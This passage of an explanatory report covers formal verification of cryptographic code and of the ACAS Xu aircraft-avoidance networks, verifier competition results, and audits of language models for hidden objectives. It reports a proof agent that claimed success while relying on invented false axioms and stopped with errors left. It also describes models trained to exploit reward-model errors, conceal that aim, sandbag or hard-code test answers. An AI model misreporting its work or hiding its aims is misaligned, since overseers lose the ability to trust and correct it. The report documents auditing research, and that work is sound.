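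A list of discovered errors doesn't show how many a reviewer would miss. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested this by planting errors. For each of 12 small Python programming tasks, they prepared one sound and one defective package, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. The checker accepted the proofs in all 24 packages.

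The defects were of four types, with three packages for each:

- The specification demanded too little.
- The proof concerned a different program from the one supplied.
- The rules describing Python were wrong.
- An added rule let the proof skip part of the program without justification. In one case, it skipped an incorrect section and simply supplied the required result.

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then audited each package separately, without knowing which were defective. It could read all the files and run the tools for up to 20 minutes. In the first round, it identified 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. The AI service was out of capacity for the other two audits and returned no report. The model found both defects when each audit was retried once.

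With a sample this small, even finding all 12 defects is compatible with a true detection rate of about 76%. The researchers also chose tasks that were easy to inspect and planted the defects themselves. A wrong constant among thousands of lines of specification may be much harder to find than an error in a short Python exercise. Still, the result supports reading specifications as well as running their proofs, because running the proofs alone would have caught none of the 12 defects.

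Similar mistakes arose in the project without anyone planting them. One specification for splitting text into words covered only four of Python's 29 whitespace characters. An early version of the rules for Python gave the remainder of 7 divided by −3 as 1, whereas Python gives −2.

### The cost of proofs and of reading

The classic figure for the effort a proof takes comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the verification work had taken about 20 person-years. About 11 of these went into the proof itself, or one person-year for roughly every 800 lines of code, and the rest went into tools and methods that others could reuse.

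AI has sharply reduced the effort needed for formal verification. Ho and colleagues at first needed about six months to verify one component of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an AI agent needed about a week to specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues do not calculate how much time AI saved, because their other tools also improved over the same period.

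Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) report in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* that their system, CryptoProver, wrote a new proof for curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $467. The original developers had reported five months of focused effort by three people. Sun and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable. People had already supplied the specifications of the public functions, a library of trusted facts and the order in which to do the proofs. The team had also spent $1,452 on an earlier attempt on the same library and used its failures to improve the system. For a smaller program, a previously unverified implementation of ChaCha20, the proofs took 15 minutes and cost $4.14 once people had written the specification.

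The earlier attempt shows why an AI system's report of success is not enough. The agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. One stated that any sequence of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five other proofs broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent's instructions prohibited both, but no program enforced those rules. A program did enforce a ban on changing the specifications, and that ban was not broken in any of the 451 rounds of work.

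Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks that reject new axioms, altered specifications and damage to other modules. They also restarted the agent for each part of the library. When they gave the same model the task without these checks or their other tools, it stopped after 7.4 hours, at a cost of $1,117, and reported that the work was complete although seven errors remained.

There is less evidence on the time and money needed to read code. In the planted-defect experiment, the AI auditor read about 776,000 tokens and wrote about 7,500 per completed audit. More than nine-tenths of the input was repeated text that the system had stored. Zhai and colleagues do not convert these figures into money. Their human expert spent about five minutes on each pair of packages, but had a description of the exact defect, whereas the AI had to find it.

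People still have to decide what the program should do and check that the specification describes that behaviour. CryptoProver's finished proof relied on 48 axioms, all of which people had accepted beforehand. Neither that proof nor the SymCrypt proof covers attacks that infer a secret key from how long a calculation takes. Microsoft looks for such leaks by testing the compiled program.

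## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

Unlike the libcrux code, whose rules programmers wrote, a neural network has rules that lie in its weights, so a proof must cover whatever behaviour training produced. Much of the research on such proofs has used an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. The prototype's networks are tiny by current standards, but the first attempt to prove ten simple statements about them took about ten days of computing and left some of the statements unresolved.

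### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu's designers worked out the best advice in advance for a large grid of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 neural networks that could replace the table. The networks imitate it and together need less than 3 megabytes.

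Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. There are five possible advisories, and the developers reduced the time to nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each advisory: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

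Each network has 300 units in six layers of 50. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds the products and a constant to get a sum *z*, and outputs max(0, *z*), a function called a ReLU. Each network has about 13,000 weights.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many encounters without a failure would put the failure rate below one in 500,000, but only for encounters like the simulated ones. A tester can check every entry in a lookup table because the number of entries is finite, but a network also gives an answer for every point between them. Trying 100 values of each of the five inputs would take 10 billion runs per network, and the network could still give a wrong advisory between two tested points.

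### Proving a bound for every input

A network with only two units shows how a proof can close these gaps. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be any numbers from 0 to 1, and let

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).

The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.

The simplest method carries ranges through the network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to reach 1 together. The units can't do this, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ are never both positive.

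Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so the property always holds.

Unfortunately, every unit whose sum can be positive or negative may need such a split, and each split can double the number of cases. For 300 units that makes up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that no clever trick is likely to avoid this growth in general, because networks can encode logic puzzles. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are each 0 or 1, then

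1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such conditions, and a tool that could quickly check any network could then quickly solve a whole class of puzzles for which no known method is always fast.

The tool, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits in practice. It searches for a counterexample, here inputs that make *y* greater than 1. At first it treats each unit's sum and output as separate unknowns and ignores the rule that connects them. This leaves only linear equations and ranges, which a standard algorithm, the simplex method, handles well. Reluplex then repairs the units whose outputs don't match their sums, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times.

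Reluplex also narrows the ranges as it runs, which can settle a question without any split. In the example, neither unit can output more than 1, so if *y* is greater than 1, both outputs must be positive. A unit with a positive output passes on its sum unchanged, so *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ would both have to be positive. This is impossible, so no counterexample exists. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the units.

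The strongest current tools use bound propagation with branching. Instead of carrying plain ranges through the network, they enclose each unit's bent function between straight lines. For a sum *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel out, and a single pass proves the property.

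Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a true property. For example, *y* ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₂ also holds, but the lines only show that *y* is at most 1, which does not help when both inputs are 0. The tool then has to branch, which means splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, *y* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, which can't exceed *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the other case works the same way. A tool drops each case as soon as the bounds settle it and splits only those that remain. Graphics processors can work through many cases at once.

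Because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, a tool can also split the input ranges rather than the units. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) did this, in one case cutting the range into 262,144 pieces. The method was up to 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. Splitting input ranges is much less practical for an image with thousands of inputs, since halving each of 3,000 ranges once would produce 2³⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

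### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties. The first four concern most or all of the networks, and each of the other six concerns a single network. The times exclude runs that hit the time limit.

| Property | Expected behaviour | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
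| 2 | In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, clear of conflict is not the advisory | Proved for 42 networks | 8 |
| 4 | The same if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly | Proved for 42 networks | 3 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | Proved | 5 |
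| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out | – |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the next is weak left or clear of conflict | Violated | 11 |
| 9 | If the intruder is near, the advisory is strong left, even after weak right | Proved | 28 |
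| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is clear of conflict | Proved | 6 |

The table's wording is looser than the properties themselves, which set exact limits on every input. The proof of property 5, for instance, covers only cases where the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away and neither aircraft flies faster than 400 feet per second.

The search took far fewer splits than the worst case. Checking property 1 took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, an average of about 37,000 per network. Still, running times varied unpredictably, from under eight minutes for the one network that satisfied property 2 to more than two days for property 6.

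The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already found this fault. The developers planned to fix it by retraining, which would mean redoing every proof about the network.

### The property that failed on 35 networks

Property 2 requires only that "clear of conflict" not be the worst of the five options when the intruder is more than 10 miles away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the other aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Reluplex reported that 35 of the 36 networks violated this property.

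Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and in all 36 the previous advisory was a turn. Some bias of this kind is sensible, because nobody could follow advice that changed every second.

This explanation is incomplete, though. It accounts for a turn having the best score, but property 2 fails only if clear of conflict has the worst score, behind turns in both directions. The results of a 2026 competition also include the nine networks in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and property 2 appears to fail on five of them. A bias towards repetition can't explain those failures. They may be harmless, since a needless turn 10 miles from another aircraft endangers no one, but showing that would need a different argument.

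Properties 1 and 2 cover the same inputs. Tools have since proved property 1 for all 45 networks, but this does not prove property 2, because "clear of conflict" can score below 1,500 and still rank last if the turns score even lower. An engineer who wanted "no needless alarms at long range" could have chosen either property to express this and reached opposite conclusions about the same networks.

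If a team accepts a failure after seeing it, the property can no longer serve as a standard for judging the network. A better response would have been to write the exception into the specification and prove the amended version. The errors in libcrux's specifications were easier to recognise because a published standard gave the correct formula. The nearest equivalent for ACAS Xu is the lookup table, but Katz and colleagues note that the networks sometimes outperform it, so a difference from the table is not always a fault.

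### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, an international competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from a year in which 13 tools took part. The ACAS Xu part had 186 questions, which covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Each tool had 116 seconds per question.

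Three tools resolved all 186 properties, finding that 139 held and 47 did not. They were α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois; PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA; and Vibecheck, a largely AI-written verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. α,β-CROWN won the competition overall, and Vibecheck came second.

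| Tool | ACAS Xu properties proved | ACAS Xu violations found | Wrong answers on ACAS Xu | Wrong answers in the main track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 94 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 58 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | 955 |

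SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching. It settled about half of the ACAS Xu questions, so the other half probably needed more elaborate methods.

The time needed to verify Property 5 has fallen by a factor of several thousand since 2017. Reluplex took more than five hours. The 2018 interval method took 217 seconds, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reduced this to 21 seconds later that year. PyRAT now takes about three seconds. Faster hardware accounts for only part of the improvement.

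The published results identify the questions only by number, but the numbers appear to follow the order of the properties. If so, the results answer all five questions on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. Property 1 holds on the four networks where Reluplex had timed out. Property 7 is false, which shows that a timeout is not evidence that a property holds. Several tools found a counterexample to property 7 in under two seconds, so at least one network can advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

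Of the 47 violations, 39 concern property 2 and six concern properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks cover situations in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, so flying straight on is reasonable. The competition counts these six as violations because it applies the properties to every network, but they are not evidence of a fault in the system.

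### Wrong answers from proof tools

Tools in the competition gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. It would have come third in 2026 without the penalties for its 94 wrong answers, most of which concerned a small network that classifies sentences.

The count of wrong answers combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. False proofs are much more dangerous, because anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, while a false proof gives an auditor nothing comparable to check. On ACAS Xu, for instance, ACT reported violations of three properties that hold, and the organisers could check these reports at once. Agate's author attributes part of the tool's poor result to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples.

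The competition's organisers can detect a false proof only if they know the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about two small vision transformers, a type of image network, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and the other tools fewer. The designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. ACT's result may be genuine, but it can't be confirmed from this set of questions.

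The organisers include a set called SoundnessBench to catch false proofs. Its designers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer came in this set, as did eight of NeuralSAT's. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, much as Lean checks proofs about cryptographic code. Auditors would then have to trust a small checker rather than a large, heavily optimised verifier.

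### Larger networks and local robustness

Nobody can write down in a formula what makes a picture a cat, so proofs about image networks usually concern local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an image *x* if it gives the same label to every image *x*′ whose pixel values each differ from those of *x* by at most a set amount ε:

|*x*′ᵢ − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an ε of 2/255 lets each value change by up to 2. People would hardly notice such a change, but it can make an ordinary network mislabel the image.

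Katz and colleagues had tested the same property on ACAS Xu, making small changes to the five inputs instead of to pixels. For one of their five starting points, Reluplex proved in six seconds that changes of up to 0.01 could not alter the advisory. It needed four hours for changes of up to 0.1, because in a larger region more units could be in either of their two cases. At another point, the network was robust to changes of 0.025 but not of 0.05, so a distance that is safe at one point may not be safe at another.

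Network size matters less than one might expect. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image network with 138 million weights, although some of these properties covered changes to only a few pixels. On a network for the TinyImageNet images, Vibecheck settled 178 of 200 questions and α,β-CROWN settled 177. On two networks for the CIFAR-100 images, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200. The designers had removed images that a simple method could handle, so these shares understate how often the tools would succeed on ordinary images. Even VGG16 is small compared with a language model with billions of weights.

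In a larger experiment, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image networks, using all 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (4.99%), even though the developers had trained these networks specifically to make proofs easier. The unfinished checks alone used almost 35 days of computing time.

A timeout rate of 5% may sound small, but it can hide which of two networks is better. The following two learned to classify the same images, with an ε of 2/255:

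| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct and proved robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Timed out | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| Possible range for correct and robust | 66.0–72.6% | 60.3–74.6% |

The last row gives the upper limit, which is the proved cases plus the timeouts. The standard network has more proofs, but the wider one could still be more robust, because the tool left more than twice as many of its images undecided. An auditor who compared only the proved shares would partly be measuring how easy each network is to verify.

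Stronger guarantees also come with lower accuracy. At an ε of 8/255, the standard design labelled 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and the tool proved 35.5% robust. Almost no checks timed out, so the 35.5% figure reflects the network's behaviour rather than the tool's limits.

Each of these proofs covers only images close to one test image, and the percentages are estimates from a sample. Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report the share of images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly.

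### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, so then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors may add up the same weighted sum in different orders, so two machines with identical weights can produce slightly different scores. If two advisories have almost equal scores, that difference could change the aircraft's turn.

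Verifiers also use rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues used them in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated the equations if it exceeded a millionth. They acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

Later results justified their caution. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reports, after a rerun of Reluplex, that a rounding bug had made it return false counterexamples on two safe networks. In the 2026 results, Property 2 appears to hold on two of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, though they had reported only one. At least one of their 35 violations was therefore probably a tool error.

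Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another presented an input just outside the permitted range as a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, the input must lie exactly within the range. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check whether the output breaks the property.

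They still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output. Suppose the property is that *y* never exceeds 1, and a tool submits an input for which it calculated 1.00002. If the organisers' software gives 0.99998, the tool receives full points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a competitor that reported a proof, so both answers can earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and point out that even their reference calculation involves rounding.

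An engineer can reduce the problem by proving that the right advisory wins by a margin. If rounding changes no score by more than 0.001, a proof that the right advisory always wins by more than 0.002 also holds for the deployed network. The engineer must first establish the maximum rounding error on the actual hardware. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, though it can also use a graphics processor for speed.

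### From single decisions to whole flights

Even an exact proof of all ten properties would not show that two aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single decision. Property 3, for example, requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching. The permitted speeds add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. At equal height the turn would come too late, though the property is still a useful check that the network gives consistent advice.

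Advisories that are each acceptable can also produce an unsafe flight. For example, a network could alternate each second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. It would satisfy property 3 every time because it never advises "clear of conflict", yet the aircraft would continue almost straight towards the intruder. To rule this out, a proof must include how the aircraft moves after each advisory and what the network advises next.

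Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for whole flights. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so if it is unsafe under them, it can hardly be safe in worse conditions.

Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

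1. They take every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation, and divide these states into small cells by position, heading and speed.
2. For each cell, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. They run the network on those earlier states to see whether it would really have issued that advisory, and discard the states where it would not.
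4. They repeat this until no earlier states remain, in which case the cell is safe, or until they reach a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. The system is not yet active at that distance, so the method has found a complete path from a normal flight to a collision.

Step 3 would be impossible with infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran round the positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs to try. This rounding is deliberate and much coarser than a computer's. The size and design of the network then hardly matter, because the method only has to run it. However, any proof of safety applies only to the system with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to use the same rounding to benefit from it.

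The proof failed when it had to cover the full range of speeds. Bak and Tran then made the rounding finer until they found flights on which the original, unrounded networks also led to a collision. They could prove the rounded system safe only by restricting the speed of the aircraft carrying it. These findings apply to the early prototype, whose networks satisfy most of the ten properties, not to the lookup table it was meant to replace.

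The counterexamples are stronger evidence than the proof of safety, because both assume perfect sensors and a predictable intruder. A collision under those conditions is a clear failure, but avoiding one is weak evidence of safety when sensors are noisy or the intruder turns. The method also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at the maximum speed of 1,200 feet per second, come 2,400 feet closer between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of states would extend the method to continuous time.

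## Language models: audits with access to weights and training data

The engineers behind ACAS Xu could specify which way an aircraft should turn when another approached from the left. Nobody can specify a language model's answers that way, because it can produce any text in reply to any prompt. Auditors of language models therefore often look for faults that nobody has described in advance, such as an aim that a model acquired in training and does not disclose. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it.

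### A model with a hidden aim

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like an answer. The language model learns to write answers that score well. A reward model's predictions are sometimes wrong, and a language model can learn to exploit these errors. Marks's group trained a language model to do this. They first trained it on invented documents about reward-model research, which described 52 supposed errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these errors. Finally, they trained it not to reveal, when asked, that it aimed to exploit them.

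The model also exploited errors that it had seen only in the documents and had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models favour, and not just a list of habits. An auditor who noticed that it recommended bottled water too often had therefore found an effect of this aim rather than the aim itself.

The teams had three days and did not know how the model had been trained. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth, which could only submit prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, analyzing the model's internal activity and writing prompts designed to make it reveal what it had learned. Searching the data was the most direct, since the invented documents openly described the errors.

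With only four teams, this result is weak evidence that auditors need more than black-box access, though it is often cited as such. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of only 37%. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which mattered. The teams' skills may also have differed.

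The experiment shows that auditors with enough access can find a hidden aim, at least when the model learned it from documents they can search. They would have no such documents to find if the aim had emerged gradually from millions of ordinary examples.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with published weights, uses 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. An auditor with white-box access can record all of these numbers, but a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

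A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list *h* as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present and is never negative. Training adjusts the patterns to make the following sum as small as possible, on average over a great deal of text:

|*h* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

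The first part penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises using many patterns at once, with λ setting the balance between them. Suppose *h* has two numbers and the patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The list (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first pattern plus 1.6 times the second, for a penalty of 2.8λ. It also equals twice the third pattern, for a penalty of 2λ, so the autoencoder uses the third.

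The auditor then collects passages in which a pattern is strong and labels the pattern with a guess at what it represents. If a pattern is strong both in texts about reward models' preferences and while the model writes a recipe, the auditor has a good clue to the hidden aim. It is only a clue, because the label is a person's or another model's interpretation and may be wrong.

Auditors can also change a model's internal activity. To build a steering vector, they record the activity for pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and calculate the average difference. They then add this difference to the activity while the model writes, to try to make its answers more honest.

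### Auditing agents

Marks's experiment is hard to repeat because people who know the hidden aim can't take part again, and few experts are available. Later in 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which can start afresh any number of times. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three of these agents.

The first agent, an investigator, could question the model, search its training data and study its internal activity. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, often because it settled on an early theory and stopped looking for others. When a second program pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

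Parallel attempts help less than one might expect because attempts by the same agent tend to miss the same things. If the attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success 75% of the time. Even then, someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

The other two agents had narrower tasks. The first wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The second held hundreds of probing conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged. Anthropic used this second agent in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.

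Anthropic found that searching the training data and analysing internal activity were key to discovering the model's hidden aim. But its researchers used the same model to develop the investigator, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, addressed the problem of having only one model to test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making four versions for each behaviour and 56 models in total. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and inventing citations about AI safety.

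The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of hiding it. Half the models learned the behaviour from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The others learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. At first, many models described the planted behaviour when asked. The researchers collected these answers, rewrote them to remove the revealing parts and trained half the models to imitate the rewritten versions. They trained the other half with a method that also penalised the original answers, and this hid the behaviour better.

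An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model in the ordinary way, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool had a plain version and an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts.

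| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type of tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
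| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not need access to the model's internal activity. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 experiments, in which searching the training data was so useful, because *AuditBench* did not let its agent search that data. "Black-box" access is also broader here than usual, since it includes writing the start of the model's answer and switching off the conversation format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An outside auditor limited to such a window would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

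How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered even more. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with the stronger. The overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained from conversations. The tool probably worked better on document-trained models because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will produce similar documents when it continues raw text. On the hardest group, trained from conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

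The model in Marks's experiment had also learned about reward models from invented documents. The auditors' success may therefore be weak evidence that they could find faults that arise in other ways.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger concealment. With chat alone, the agent found one model's scepticism of laws on AI in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed patterns connected with regulation and criticism of government, but in 15 with assisted prefilling.

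User sampling worked best for the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such people. The agent then checked how the model treated staff of other companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

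### Why a useful tool can fail

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, sometimes because the agent didn't use it. The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's recorded conversations, it spotted models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. But its successes at finding models that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37, because it relied on the recordings and asked fewer questions of its own. Honesty steering often made models claim to have faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

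The agent could also misread relevant evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed patterns related to programming competitions, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

These results suggest that a small language model gained little from white-box tools in early 2026. A more capable agent or an experienced person might gain more. In a separate 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues, which *AuditBench* cites, black-box access was not enough for human teams to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests. Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access therefore still stands, but it depends on auditors having tools they can use well.

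*AuditBench* also reports success rates without a rate of false alarms, which is like reporting only the sensitivity of the sepsis model. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent worked on the premise that there was something to find. It would have produced ten suspicions even for a harmless model. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten and could not be sure that the list included the actual fault. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that arise on their own, because brief training on one subject leaves distinct traces in a model's activity.

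### What researchers have proved about transformers

No number of failed searches can prove that a model has no hidden aim. A formal proof could in principle rule one out, but so far researchers have proved only much simpler properties of transformers, the type of network behind language models.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. A computer can test them all, which proves the model's exact accuracy. Because exhaustive testing is infeasible for larger models, the researchers wanted shorter proofs that used an understanding of how the model works.

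An invented model shows how this can work. Suppose it gives each number *x* in the input a weight of 10^*x* and answers with the number that has the most weight in total. Let *m* be the largest number. The other numbers are at most *m* − 1 and there are at most three of them, so together they weigh no more than

3 × 10^(*m*−1) = 0.3 × 10^*m*.

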